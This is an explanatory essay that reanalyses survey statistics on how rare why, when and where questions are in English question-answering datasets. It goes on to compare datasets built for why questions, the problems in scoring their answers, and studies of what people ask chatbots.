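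## The survey of 60 datasets: how scarce why, when and where questions are

The question-word shares given so far for single datasets, such as the 1.7% of why questions in MS MARCO, come from Dzendzik and colleagues' survey of 60 English datasets from 2013 to 2020. They calculated their overall figures, such as the 1.5% of questions that start with "why", by pooling the questions from all the datasets, so large datasets dominate these figures. A program generated the largest dataset, emrQA, by inserting medical terms into a few hundred question templates.

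### The pooled count

Besides cloze items, Dzendzik and colleagues left out almost 19 million entries from WikiReading and two similar datasets, because the entries are closer to database queries than to questions. In one WikiReading item, the passage is about a courtier named Cecily Bulstrode. The query is "sex or gender", and the answer is "female".

This left about 6.8 million questions. Many occur more than once, so Dzendzik and colleagues also counted each distinct question only once:

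| First word | All questions | Share | Unique questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 1,520,443 | 22.46% | 1,089,522 | 24.32% |
| When | 139,809 | 2.07% | 118,002 | 2.63% |
| Where | 157,649 | 2.33% | 121,355 | 2.71% |
| Which | 280,760 | 4.15% | 128,859 | 2.88% |
| Why | 98,440 | 1.45% | 70,873 | 1.58% |
| How | 473,790 | 7.00% | 396,188 | 8.84% |
| Who or whose | 397,523 | 5.87% | 298,260 | 6.66% |
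| Yes/no verb | 2,241,553 | 33.12% | 1,262,222 | 28.18% |
| Other | 1,458,278 | 21.55% | 994,551 | 22.20% |

A third of the questions in the pool are repeats. Removing them hardly changes the share of "why" questions, but it cuts the number of "which" questions by more than half. That makes "which" questions nearly as rare as "where" and "when" questions, although the survey describes only "why", "when" and "where" questions as under-represented.

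Some figures in the survey's appendix don't match this table. According to the appendix, 26.57% of unique questions contain "what", 4.49% ask "which" and 16.73% contain none of the question words, compared with 24.32%, 2.88% and 22.20% in the table. The appendix may have counted question words anywhere in a question, which would move "In which country was Einstein born?" from "other" to "which". But that wouldn't explain why its figure for "who" is slightly lower than the table's. The appendix gives no separate figure for "why", and its "about 3%" for when and where questions agrees with the table after rounding.

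The survey also breaks the questions down by dataset, with 43 rows for 42 datasets because MCTest has two parts. It leaves out the other 18 datasets, 12 of them because they consist of cloze items or queries. The rows add up to 6,783,216 questions, about 15,000 more than the pooled table. The difference is too small to matter here, so the breakdown can show which datasets the 1.5% depends on.

### emrQA and the other large datasets

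Four datasets supply 68% of the questions in the pool. emrQA supplies 29% (1,980,621 questions), MS MARCO 15%, TriviaQA 12%, and AmazonQA, which contains shoppers' questions about products, another 12%.

Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *emrQA*, wanted to train programs to answer doctors' questions about a patient's records. Privacy rules and the need for medical expertise made it impractical to hire crowdworkers, so they had a program produce the questions in four steps:

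1. They gathered 976 questions by asking doctors at the US Veterans Administration what they often want to know from a record. They added 5,696 questions that medical experts had written about 71 patients, and 15 from an older study of doctors.
2. Software replaced the medical terms with placeholders, so that "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of (medication)?" After experts had corrected the results, 680 templates remained.
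3. A doctor wrote a formula for each template that states what it asks for. Many templates ask for the same thing, so there are only 94 different formulas.
4. A program filled the placeholders from hospital notes in which experts had already marked drugs, doses, illnesses and tests for other research. If a note gave 40 mg of nitroglycerin, the program could produce "What is the dosage of nitroglycerin?" and use the line with the dose as the answer.

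emrQA therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of dataset. Some of its questions started as things doctors wanted to know, but a program decided how often each one appears.

The mix of first words in emrQA partly reflects how the templates are worded. One formula covers questions about how a patient's illness was treated, and the seven templates that Pampari and colleagues list for it include "How was the (problem) managed?", "What treatments for (problem) has this patient tried?" and "Has the patient ever received treatment for (problem)?" A first-word count puts these under how, what and yes/no, although they share the same formula. Yes/no verbs start 74% of emrQA's questions, and emrQA supplies about two-thirds of the yes/no questions in the pool.

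emrQA has almost no "where" questions. Its placeholders stand for problems, tests, treatments, medications and the way a patient takes them, and none stands for a place. Only 0.5% of the questions start with "when", but 18% of the 105 questions that Pampari and colleagues examined required reasoning about time, such as one that asked for the results of a blood test on a particular date.

Why questions make up 1.4% of emrQA, but that is about 27,700 questions, more than any other dataset contributes and over a quarter of the why questions in the pool. One asks why a patient has been prescribed a blood pressure drug, and the answer is a line in the patient's notes that begins "For HTN control", meaning control of high blood pressure.

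These questions are much less varied than their number suggests. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, studied the two largest parts of emrQA, which contain more than 1.1 million questions made from 219 templates. A program trained on a fifth of the questions in one part and a twentieth of those in the other did about as well as one trained on all of them.

The size of emrQA is uncertain. The survey's overview lists 456,000 questions, in line with the 455,837 question-answer pairs that Pampari and colleagues report, but the first-word count includes more than four times as many. TriviaQA has 96,000 questions in the overview and 800,827 in the count. The second figure is close to TriviaQA's 801,194 passages, so the survey probably counted each question once for every document that came with it.

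### Other ways to weigh the datasets

The breakdown gives each dataset's size and percentages, so the pooled shares can be recalculated without emrQA. Multiplying each dataset's size by its share of why questions and adding the results gives about 97,960 why questions. Removing emrQA's 27,730 leaves 70,230 among the remaining 4,802,595 questions, or 1.5%. The share stays the same because emrQA's 1.4% is very close to the average of the other datasets.

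By contrast, leaving out emrQA raises the share of where questions from 2.3% to 3.3%, because the dataset adds almost two million questions to the total but hardly any where questions. The share of when questions also rises, from 2.1% to 2.7%.

Other ways of weighing the datasets give a wider range of results:

| Method | Why | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, as in the survey | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
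| Each unique question once | 1.6% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| emrQA at its published size of 455,837 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Without emrQA | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Without the four largest datasets | 2.2% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Only questions that start with a question word | 3.2% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Mean of the 43 rows | 3.7% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Median of the 43 rows | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.2% |

The sixth row leaves out the yes/no and "other" groups, which together make up 55% of the pool. Questions in these groups by definition can't start with "why", "when" or "where", so a dataset of yes/no questions lowers the shares of all three, whatever its topic.

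The last two rows give every dataset equal weight, whether it has a thousand questions or two million. The mean for why questions is about four times the median because they make up a large share of a few datasets. Removing Cosmos QA alone would lower the mean from 3.7% to 3.0%. Similarly, bAbI accounts for almost a fifth of the mean for where questions.

The median is a better guide to what a researcher would find in a typical dataset. In half of the rows, fewer than 1% of questions start with "why", and in 11 rows the figure rounds to zero. "Where" questions are less scarce, making up at least 5% of the questions in 15 of the 43 rows. No method in the table puts the share of "why", "when" or "where" questions much above 5%, so the finding that they are scarce doesn't depend on emrQA, although the survey's figures for "when" and "where" questions do.

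### Stories and encyclopedias

Nine datasets in the breakdown have at least 5% why questions: Cosmos QA, BiPaR, MCTest, MCScript, MovieQA, NarrativeQA, RACE, DREAM and MultiRC. Together they contain only 3% of the pool but 31% of its why questions. Most are about stories or everyday events. Grouping datasets by their texts and by who supplied the questions gives a fairly clear pattern:

| Texts | Who supplied the questions | Share of why questions |
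|---|---|---|
| Stories, film plots and everyday events | Mostly crowdworkers | Cosmos QA 34.2%, BiPaR 15.7%, MCTest 12.0%, MCScript 11.6%, MovieQA 11.0%, NarrativeQA 9.8%, DuoRC 2.5%, MCScript2.0 0.7% |
| English exams for language learners | Exam writers | RACE 8.5%, DREAM 8.5%, RACE-C 4.4% |
| Wikipedia articles | Mostly crowdworkers | QuAC 2.8%, SQuAD 1.4%, SQuAD 2.0 1.4%, TyDi QA 0.8%, TurkQA 0.2%, IIRC 0.2%, DROP 0.1%, HotpotQA 0.0% |
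| Wikipedia articles | Search engine users | Natural Questions 1.2%, BoolQ 0%, WikiQA 0% |
| School science | Exam writers or crowdworkers | ARC 0.9%, OpenBookQA 0.6%, QASC 0.5% |

The share of why questions seems to depend more on the kind of text than on who wrote the questions. Crowdworkers wrote questions for both the first and the third group, but the median share of why questions is 11.3% in the first and 0.5% in the third. For Wikipedia articles, why questions are rare whether they come from crowdworkers or search users. Exam writers also asked "why" much more often in language exams than in science exams.

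This fits the earlier observations that fictional characters act for reasons and that Wikipedia is full of dates and names. But the kind of text depends partly on the researchers' aims. Those who wanted questions about motives would naturally choose stories, and may also have chosen instructions and answer formats that encouraged such questions.

Some exceptions show how much those choices matter. For both MCScript and MCScript2.0, crowdworkers wrote short accounts of everyday activities, and other workers wrote questions about the same activities. Yet why questions fell from 11.6% in the first to 0.7% in the second, while when questions rose from 5.8% to 27.9%. According to its subtitle, MCScript2.0 focuses on "script events and participants", which may explain why so many of its questions ask when something happened. WikiMovies and MovieQA both cover films, but the WikiMovies questions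 come partly from a database of film facts, and practically none start with "why".

News stories give even stronger evidence that texts alone don't determine the mix of questions. *Inquisitive Question Generation for High Level Text Comprehension* describes INQUISITIVE, a collection of about 19,000 questions on 1,500 news articles. Crowdworkers read the first five sentences of an article one at a time and could ask up to three questions about each before seeing the next. The researchers wanted questions that would help the reader understand the story, and nobody had to check that the article answered them. When a sentence described rain as "relentless", one worker asked why it was relentless and another asked how heavy rain has to be to count as relentless.

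At least 22% of the questions in INQUISITIVE start with "why", counting only the seven such openings among the 15 most common, like "why did" and "why is". In NewsQA the share is 0.1%, although both datasets used nearly the same type of text and worker, with crowdworkers asking about news articles they hadn't read in full. The NewsQA instructions, which Trischler and colleagues reproduce in their paper, told workers not to write why questions.

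The annotators for TyDi QA, like the workers for INQUISITIVE, asked questions out of curiosity, but they had seen only the opening words of a Wikipedia article, and 0.8% of their questions start with "why". They read much less than the INQUISITIVE workers, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it suggests that asking people to be curious produces many why questions only if the text gives them events to be curious about.

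Most datasets of stories have few when questions (1.6% in NarrativeQA, 1.2% in MovieQA and 0.2% in Cosmos QA), while many of those based on Wikipedia have more. Where questions usually make up 7% to 11% of story datasets, but their share varies widely in Wikipedia datasets. Dzendzik and colleagues advise makers of new datasets to use Wikipedia less, because language models have already learned from it and may answer correctly without the passage. If researchers turned to stories instead, they would probably get more why and where questions but fewer when questions.

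### The claimed move from programs to users

Dzendzik and colleagues also observe a move "from synthetically generated data through crowdsourcing towards spontaneously created", and from smaller datasets to larger ones. They don't give a count to support this, but their overview lists the size of each dataset and where its questions came from. Sorted by the year of the publication cited for each, the 60 datasets break down as follows:

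| Year | Datasets | Made at least partly by program | Crowdworkers took part | Questions from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2015 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2018 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 2019 | 14 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2020 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

A dataset can appear in more than one of the last three columns, and some appear in none, such as those made from exams. The labels are fairly rough. For example, the survey counts BoolQ under both users and crowdworkers, because users typed the questions and paid annotators found the answers.

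Programs generated at least some of the questions in 12 of the 20 datasets from 2015 to 2017, but in only 5 of the 38 from 2018 to 2020.

The datasets show the rest of the sequence less clearly. Crowdworkers wrote both of the 2013 datasets, MCTest and TurkQA, so crowdsourcing didn't come after generation. They contributed to 37 of the 60 datasets, including most of those from each year after 2016. Rogers and colleagues regard widespread crowdsourcing as the key resource behind the growth in datasets from 2013 to 2020.

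The move towards users' questions is weaker still. WikiQA used questions from Bing as early as 2015, and MS MARCO followed in 2016. Users supplied questions for 2 of the 20 datasets (10%) from 2015 to 2017 and 5 of the 38 (13%) from 2018 to 2020. Four of those five appeared in 2019, and two of the four contain overlapping sets of questions from Amazon. A single year with several such datasets is weak evidence for a trend, particularly as crowdworkers worked on six of the seven datasets from 2020.

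The claim is more convincing if it refers to the number of questions. The seven datasets with users' questions make up a third of the first-word pool, mainly because of MS MARCO and AmazonQA. Their share is this large only because the pool leaves out the largest generated datasets: WikiReading (18.9 million items), BookTest (14 million), WikiSuggest (3.5 million) and CNN/Daily Mail (1.4 million). Programs made all or part of each, and all four appeared before 2018.

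Datasets grew at first, from the 2,640 questions of MCTest to the millions of items in WikiReading, but the typical dataset has since shrunk. Based on the sizes in the survey's overview, the median was about 108,000 questions in 2016, 98,000 in 2017, 51,000 in 2018 and 28,000 in 2019. This is probably because researchers already had large datasets for general training and turned to smaller ones that test something specific, such as common sense or reasoning with numbers.

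The survey therefore supports a narrower version of the claim, that new program-generated datasets became rare after 2017, crowdworkers remained the main source of questions, and a few large collections of users' questions appeared. This change alone would not have produced more why questions. In the seven datasets with users' questions, about 1.2% of all questions start with "why", slightly less than in the whole pool.

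Since then, programs have returned as a source of questions, though in medicine researchers had never stopped using them. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2024), in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, found that researchers had used templates to build all the large datasets on patient records, and that emrQA was by far the most widely used. *Autodata* (2026) describes AI agents that write scientific and mathematical questions for training other models. In a sample of 687 of these questions, about half mainly required reasoning and a fifth mainly required knowledge.

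*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) also uses simple templates to generate 14,261 questions about what characters in a story know or believe. In one template, the question is in which container a person will search for an object. The answer is a place, as in bAbI's where questions, but a first-word count would put the question under "other".

### Scarce compared with what

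Dzendzik and colleagues describe a "scarcity" of why, when and where questions but don't say how many a dataset should have, which depends on what the dataset is for.

Where, when and why questions are scarce if a dataset should test every question word equally, as the Remedia exercises did. Each of the seven groups would then have 14% of the questions in the pool that start with a question word. Half of these questions start with "what", while where questions make up 5.1%, when questions 4.6% and why questions 3.2%. Which questions, at 9.1%, are also scarce by this standard.

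Why, when and where questions are hardly scarce if a dataset should reflect what people ask a search engine. In MS MARCO, why questions make up 2.6% of the queries that start with a question word, when questions 4.1% and where questions 5.3%. These figures are very close to the pool's, partly because MS MARCO supplies about a fifth of the pool's questions that start with a question word. An estimate common in the early 2000s put why questions at about 5% of such questions, which is higher than the pool's 3.2% but less than double.

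A dataset could also aim to cover what readers want to know as they read. INQUISITIVE is the best evidence of what that is, and it suggests a very large shortage of why questions, which are at least 15 times as common there as in the pool. Its workers had to ask about sentences they had just read, often before the article had explained anything, so why questions may be more common there than in ordinary reading. It also includes questions the article never answers, which many question-answering datasets can't use.

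For training a program, the number of why questions may matter more than their share. Verberne (2006) collected 395 why questions, with answers and source texts, to develop a system that could answer them. The pool has about 98,000, roughly 250 times as many. Even without emrQA's repetitive ones, about 70,000 remain, so a researcher could assemble a sizeable training collection from existing datasets. But the questions would come from very different sources, including search queries, film plots and blog posts, and their answers would be in several formats.

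An uneven mix of questions makes a program's weaknesses harder to find, even if the mix matches what people ask. *A Non-Factoid Question-Answering Taxonomy*, which classifies questions that call for more than a short fact, also finds that some categories are much rarer than others in existing datasets. It warns that systems may therefore perform poorly on the difficult categories, and proposes its classification partly to help build more balanced tests.

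No one planned the mix of questions in the pool. Rogers and colleagues describe a period of little coordination, in which research groups mostly just kept track of their competitors' work. Each group chose texts, instructions and formats for its own purposes, and the 1.5% resulted from those choices.

Dzendzik and colleagues recommend that makers of new datasets report how often each question word occurs. Some recent dataset papers report question types, but in ways that are hard to compare. *NCTB-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions on Bangla textbooks, sorts its questions by a mixture of meaning and form. It classes 7% as causal and more than half as "others". *FarsiMCQGen* (2025), a collection of generated multiple-choice questions in Persian, sorts by question word, but none of its seven types is "why".

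## Cosmos QA, TellMeWhy, WikiWhy and CommonWhy: datasets made to supply why questions

The why questions in general datasets are a by-product, and collections made specifically for why questions used to be small. *TellMeWhy* (Lal, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier ones with 695 questions about Wikipedia articles and 2,854 about the image editor Photoshop. Cosmos QA, TellMeWhy, WikiWhy and CommonWhy are several times larger. Their makers asked crowdworkers for questions about reasons or generated them with a program, and then had to decide which answers to accept. This is harder for why questions than for questions about dates, partly because an event can have several reasons.

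### Where people do ask why

People ask why questions much more often on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where other users answer in simple terms, than in search engines. One user asked why Oreos soften when they go stale, while bread hardens. The answer was that an Oreo is drier than the air and absorbs moisture, while a loaf is moister and loses it.

Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected 272,000 questions from this forum for *ELI5*, each with an answer that other users had rated well. By their count, 44.8% of the questions start with "why", compared with 1.7% in MS MARCO. The shares for all the question words add up to 112%, so the count contains some error, but scaling them down to 100% would still leave "why" at 40%.

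The survey's breakdown by dataset doesn't include ELI5. Adding it would raise the share of why questions in the pool from 1.5% to about 3%. But ELI5 doesn't measure how often people ask why in general, because its questions come from a forum where people go for explanations.

ELI5 is also awkward to use as a test. The questions average 42 words, because many users add a paragraph of background, and the answers average 131. The questions don't come with passages, so Fan and colleagues compiled extracts from web pages. When they checked 500 items, the extracts contained the full answer for only 65% of them.

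### Why questions made to order

Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built *Cosmos QA* by giving crowdworkers paragraphs from personal blogs and asking for questions that take common sense to answer. The researchers suggested four subjects: the causes of an event, its effects, likely facts about someone or something, and what would have happened in other circumstances. Workers wrote up to two questions per paragraph, with right and wrong answers for each. At the reported pay, they had nearly three minutes for this, whereas SQuAD's workers had four minutes for five questions.

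In one Cosmos QA paragraph, the writer describes needing someone to dress them every morning and tie their shoes. The question asks for a possible reason, and the right option is that the writer has a physical disability, which the paragraph never mentions. More than 83% of the right answers in Cosmos QA are likewise not mentioned in their paragraphs. This question starts with "What's a possible reason", so a first-word count would not include it among the why questions. The survey's figure of 34.2% why questions therefore understates how many questions ask for a reason.

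Lal and colleagues used a program to write the questions for TellMeWhy. It analysed the grammar of each sentence in a five-sentence story and rearranged the words, so that a sentence about Cam ordering a pizza became "Why did Cam order a pizza?" Unlike the program behind CNN/Daily Mail, this one didn't have the answers, because the original sentence didn't give the reason. So for each of the 30,519 questions, three crowdworkers completed a sentence such as "Cam ordered a pizza because" in their own words.

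For 28.8% of the questions, at least two of the three workers reported that the story didn't state the answer. The figure rises to 55% for questions about the first action in a story, which no earlier sentence can explain. In the pizza story, for example, the later sentences describe how the shop forgot to slice the pizza and Cam had to use a chef's knife, but not why Cam ordered it. The workers had to infer the reason, and one answered that Cam was hungry.

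WikiWhy, by contrast, starts from reasons that a text does state. In *WIKIWHY*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2022) searched quality-reviewed Wikipedia articles for phrases such as "because", "due to" and "as a result". Crowdworkers turned the statements into why questions with answers, adding enough detail for each question to make sense without the passage. Workers then explained, one sentence at a time, how the cause leads to the effect. One of the 9,406 questions asks why precipitation is decreasing in the Tigris and Euphrates river basin. The answer is climate change, and the explanation has to state how a changing climate leads to less rain there.

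The newest of the four, CommonWhy, appeared in May 2026 and contains 15,000 questions. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, produced them from general rules and from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and other things:

1. They took rules from existing tests of common sense and had the language model GPT-5.1 propose more. Two people checked each new rule. According to one rule, people don't need a visa to attend an event in a country that exempts their fellow citizens from short-term visas.
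2. They rewrote each rule as a question with blanks, such as "Why wouldn't (person) require a visa to attend (event)?", and an answer.
3. A program searched Wikidata for people, events and countries that fit the rule. One match was the German politician Katarina Barley and the 2024 Champions League final in London.
4. Two annotators looked through the Wikidata facts for other possible reasons. Barley also has British citizenship and diplomatic status, and either would explain why she needs no visa. The researchers kept only the reasons that both annotators had found.

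The five datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Questions | Who or what wrote the questions | Where the reason is | Main way of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 272,000 | Reddit users | Often in web pages | Word overlap, people's preferences |
| Cosmos QA | 35,588 | Crowdworkers | Mostly unstated | Multiple choice |
| TellMeWhy | 30,519 | A program, from story sentences | Unstated for 29% | People's ratings |
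| WikiWhy | 9,406 | Crowdworkers, from Wikipedia sentences | Stated, but not how it leads to the effect | Sentence similarity, people's ratings |
| CommonWhy | 15,000 | A program, from rules and Wikidata | Unstated, but follows from stored facts | A language model as judge |

Only ELI5 contains spontaneous questions. For the other datasets, researchers went back to crowdworkers and programs, which the field had been moving away from, according to the survey. This let them control what each question requires, such as a reason that the text leaves out. But the questions give little evidence of what people want to know. Few people would wonder why Katarina Barley didn't need a visa for a football match, and a reader of the pizza story would be more likely to ask why the shop hadn't sliced it.

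### Deciding whether a reason is right

Multiple choice avoids most of the difficulty. Three further workers answered each Cosmos QA question, and Huang and colleagues kept the question only if at least two chose the intended option and all three found the item satisfactory. A program's score is the share of questions it gets right. The best program in 2019 scored 68.4%, against 94% for people. In 2026, Toroghi and colleagues described language models' performance on existing tests of general common sense as near-ideal, although they don't give a result for Cosmos QA.

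However, recognising a reason is easier than thinking of one. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, write its own answers to 200 of the questions. They counted an answer as correct only if three workers all found it plausible. GPT-2 answered 11% of the questions correctly, or 29% after training on Cosmos QA.

TellMeWhy uses people to judge answers directly. Three workers see the story, the question and one answer, and each rates on a five-point scale whether the answer is grammatical and whether it "is valid and makes sense with the story". Lal and colleagues first tested this on human-written answers to 464 questions. Most of an answer's raters judged it valid in 95% of cases, and the raters agreed closely with one another. Two language models of the time, T5 and UnifiedQA, wrote mostly grammatical answers, but far fewer of them were valid, especially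 when the story didn't state the reason.

This procedure lets raters accept a good reason that nobody anticipated, but it is slow and expensive, so Lal and colleagues checked whether automatic scores could replace it. Scores based on shared words were almost unrelated to the human ratings. Scores that use a language model to compare meanings did only slightly better, even when all three human answers served as references.

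In WikiWhy, a program has to explain how the cause produces the effect. Ho and colleagues write this requirement as a formula:

C ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ ⊢ E

C is the cause, E is the effect, and each S is a sentence of the explanation. The formula means that the effect must follow from the cause and the sentences together. No program checks this. The automatic score measures how similar each sentence is to each sentence of the reference explanation, and counts a pair as a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It then combines precision and recall into an F1, as is done for single words. A stricter version also requires the matching sentences to be in the same order.

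Ho and colleagues compared these scores with the judgements of three students. The stricter score had only a modest correlation, 0.35, with the students' view of whether two explanations were similar (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The students also judged samples of 50 explanations by GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time:

| What GPT-3 received | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|
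| The cause and the effect | 66% |
| The question, and an answer that other programs had found in Wikipedia | 38.7% |
| The question only | 14% |

In the last setting, the students judged 72% of the explanations to be logically sound, although only 14% were correct. GPT-3 may often have given a sensible account of a different cause from the one in Wikipedia. WikiWhy has only one accepted cause for each effect, so a wrong answer can't easily be distinguished from a different correct one.

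CommonWhy reduces this problem by listing several reasons where the annotators found them. Another language model, GPT-4o, checks whether an answer is logically equivalent to at least one of them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, gave an accepted reason for about 68% of the questions, GPT-5.1 for 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for 45%. These are the newest results for any of the four datasets, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. Some rejected answers may have been right, because the list left out valid reasons that only one annotator had noticed.

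The models would have ranked very differently by word overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest ROUGE-L score, but o3 gave an accepted reason for far more questions.

### The trouble with scoring ELI5

ELI5's long answers are the hardest to score. Fan and colleagues used ROUGE but also had people compare answers, and they preferred the Reddit answer to any program's in at least 85.5% of cases. Two years later, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public ranking for ELI5 and then showed how little that meant. They scored several things that nobody would accept as an answer:

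| Text scored against the Reddit answers | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier published system | 16.1 |
| The Reddit answer to a randomly chosen other question | 16.2 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| The longest Reddit answer to the question | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question five times scored higher on ROUGE-L than a published system did, and the new system scored higher than a genuine answer. Krishna and colleagues repeated the question because longer answers get higher ROUGE-L scores. But when people compared the new system's answers with the longest Reddit answers, 68% preferred the Reddit answer and only 14% the system's. Krishna and colleagues attribute the metric's failure to the length of the answers and to questions like "What causes traffic?", which have many good answers that share few words.

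The annotators in this study, mostly computer science students, also found many of the subjects unfamiliar and had difficulty judging whether an answer was correct. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, therefore hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave two causes and the Reddit answer gave only one, but noted that both left out genetics.

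The experts chose GPT-3's answer over the Reddit answer 62% of the time, a big change from the earlier results. They disagreed in about one in five comparisons, often because they valued different things, such as completeness or accuracy. None of the automatic scores predicted their choices well. ROUGE matched the experts 58% of the time, while picking the longer answer matched them 68% of the time. *LFQA-E* (2024) objects that these experts had no reference answers to judge by. But the 17 automatic measures it tested against expert-checked references also failed.

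Language models have since become better than word-overlap scores at judging answers. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had seven language models answer 200 questions from the website Yahoo! Answers, 31% of which asked for reasons. They compared people's ratings of the answers with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, and with ratings from an OpenAI model given detailed instructions. Depending on which model wrote the answers, the correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 for the OpenAI model and from −0.14 to 0.29 for ROUGE-L.

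Xian and colleagues also found that language models rate their own answers too highly and rarely give a long answer a low score. These biases probably matter less in CommonWhy, where the judge only compares an answer with a list of reasons, than in ELI5, which has no such list. Some current tests of long answers similarly use a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain. Researchers still use ELI5, partly to train models. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses about 10,400 ELI5 questions to train a model and 1,056 to test it.

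### Shortcuts and common knowledge

Even with perfect scoring, a right answer may not show that a program has connected the cause with the effect. It could have picked up a pattern in the wording or offered a reason that fits almost any story. Huang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in Cosmos QA by hiding parts of each item, as Kaushik and Lipton had done with earlier datasets. They used a version of BERT that they trained on the incomplete items:

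| What the network received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 25% |
| The answer options | 40.3% |
| The options and the question | 55.9% |
| The options and the paragraph | 64.5% |
| Everything | 67.1% |

The network did much better than chance without the blog paragraph or the question, so the right options must differ from the wrong ones in some general way. They may be more plausible. Adding the paragraph to the question and options raised the score by only 11 percentage points. The question contributed less than 3, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the small number of question types. If all four options describe what someone did next, the network can predict the question from them.

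Simple word matching, however, which worked well on SQuAD, scored 24.9% on Cosmos QA, no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues had encouraged workers to put words from the paragraph in the wrong options and to avoid them in the right one. They also replaced the right option with "None of the above" if a worker reported that a question needed neither the paragraph nor common sense. Still, a score of 56% without the paragraph is high for a test of reading.

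A different objection to TellMeWhy is that people can guess some of its answers without the story, such as that Cam ordered a pizza because he was hungry. Lal and colleagues would reply that they want to test exactly this kind of knowledge, since writers leave out such reasons because readers can supply them. That is a fair defence as long as the answer also depends on the story, as it does when Rudy buys several brands of bottled water to find out whether they taste the same. A program that ignored that story would probably answer that he was thirsty.

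The models of 2021 mostly made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to the text. In 59% of T5's answers, more than nine-tenths of the words came from the story, compared with 35% of people's answers. Copying works only when the story states the reason, which it doesn't for 29% of the questions.

Toroghi and colleagues criticise WikiWhy because a program can answer most of its questions by finding and rewording a sentence from Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues' results support this, since an ordinary search program ranked the right passage first for 81% of the questions. But the criticism applies only to the answers, because workers had to write the explanations themselves. GPT-3 often failed at the explanations by just restating that the cause led to the effect. Language models may also have memorised the Wikipedia articles, though GPT-3 scored 14% when given only the question, which suggests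 that it hadn't memorised many of the answers in usable form. A newer model might do much better from memory.

To test how much familiarity with the subject matters, Toroghi and colleagues split the CommonWhy questions into two halves based on the same rules, one about well-known people and things and the other about obscure ones. GPT-5.1 did 3.4 percentage points worse on the obscure half and o3 did 0.6 points worse, so memorised answers can't explain much of their success.

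But a small gap could also mean that the models barely needed the facts. The visa question can almost be answered from its wording alone, because anyone who knows how visas work can suggest that Barley's citizenship exempts her. Toroghi and colleagues found that even answers the judge accepted often contained claims that neither Wikidata nor Wikipedia supported, especially about obscure subjects. This is consistent with models sometimes getting the general reason right and making up the details. Replacing each name with an invented one would test this directly, since a model that still gave an accepted reason couldn't have relied on facts about the person.

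## Chatbot logs and current tests: what people ask and what models are asked

The older datasets may have few why questions because people didn't expect search engines to answer them well. Chatbot logs can help test this explanation, and the evidence suggests it is partly right, although the largest study of chatbot use sorts messages by purpose, not by question word. Researchers still train and test language models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and the last two have almost no why questions.

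### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyses a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations. A language model sorted the messages, so the researchers didn't have to read them. Around 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025.

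"Specific information", meaning facts about people, places and other things, was the largest of about two dozen topics, with 18.3% of conversations. Editing or criticising a text the user supplied made up 10.6%, tutoring 10.2% and how-to advice 8.5%.

Each topic can include several types of question. Asking when a museum opens, where it is or why it closed all counts as seeking specific information, and tutoring may include many why questions. The 18.3% therefore doesn't measure how common any question word is.

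The study also sorted messages by what the user was trying to do. According to OpenAI, 49% were "asking", meaning requests for information or advice, 40% were "doing", such as having the chatbot draft a text or write a program, and 11% were "expressing", which includes personal reflection and play. A share of all messages in a chat log therefore isn't directly comparable with a share of a dataset that contains only questions. If why questions made up 4% of the "asking" messages, they would make up only about 2% of all messages.

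### How the public logs differ

Researchers who want to read actual messages mostly use public collections. Two of the best known are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose makers recorded conversations on open websites that offered access to language models. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, sorted both collections with the same classification scheme that Chatterji and colleagues had used:

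| Topic | ChatGPT | WildChat | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Editing or criticising a text | 10.6% | 13.2% | 6.5% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
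| Writing fiction | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Questions about the model itself | 0.4% | 1.1% | 4.7% |

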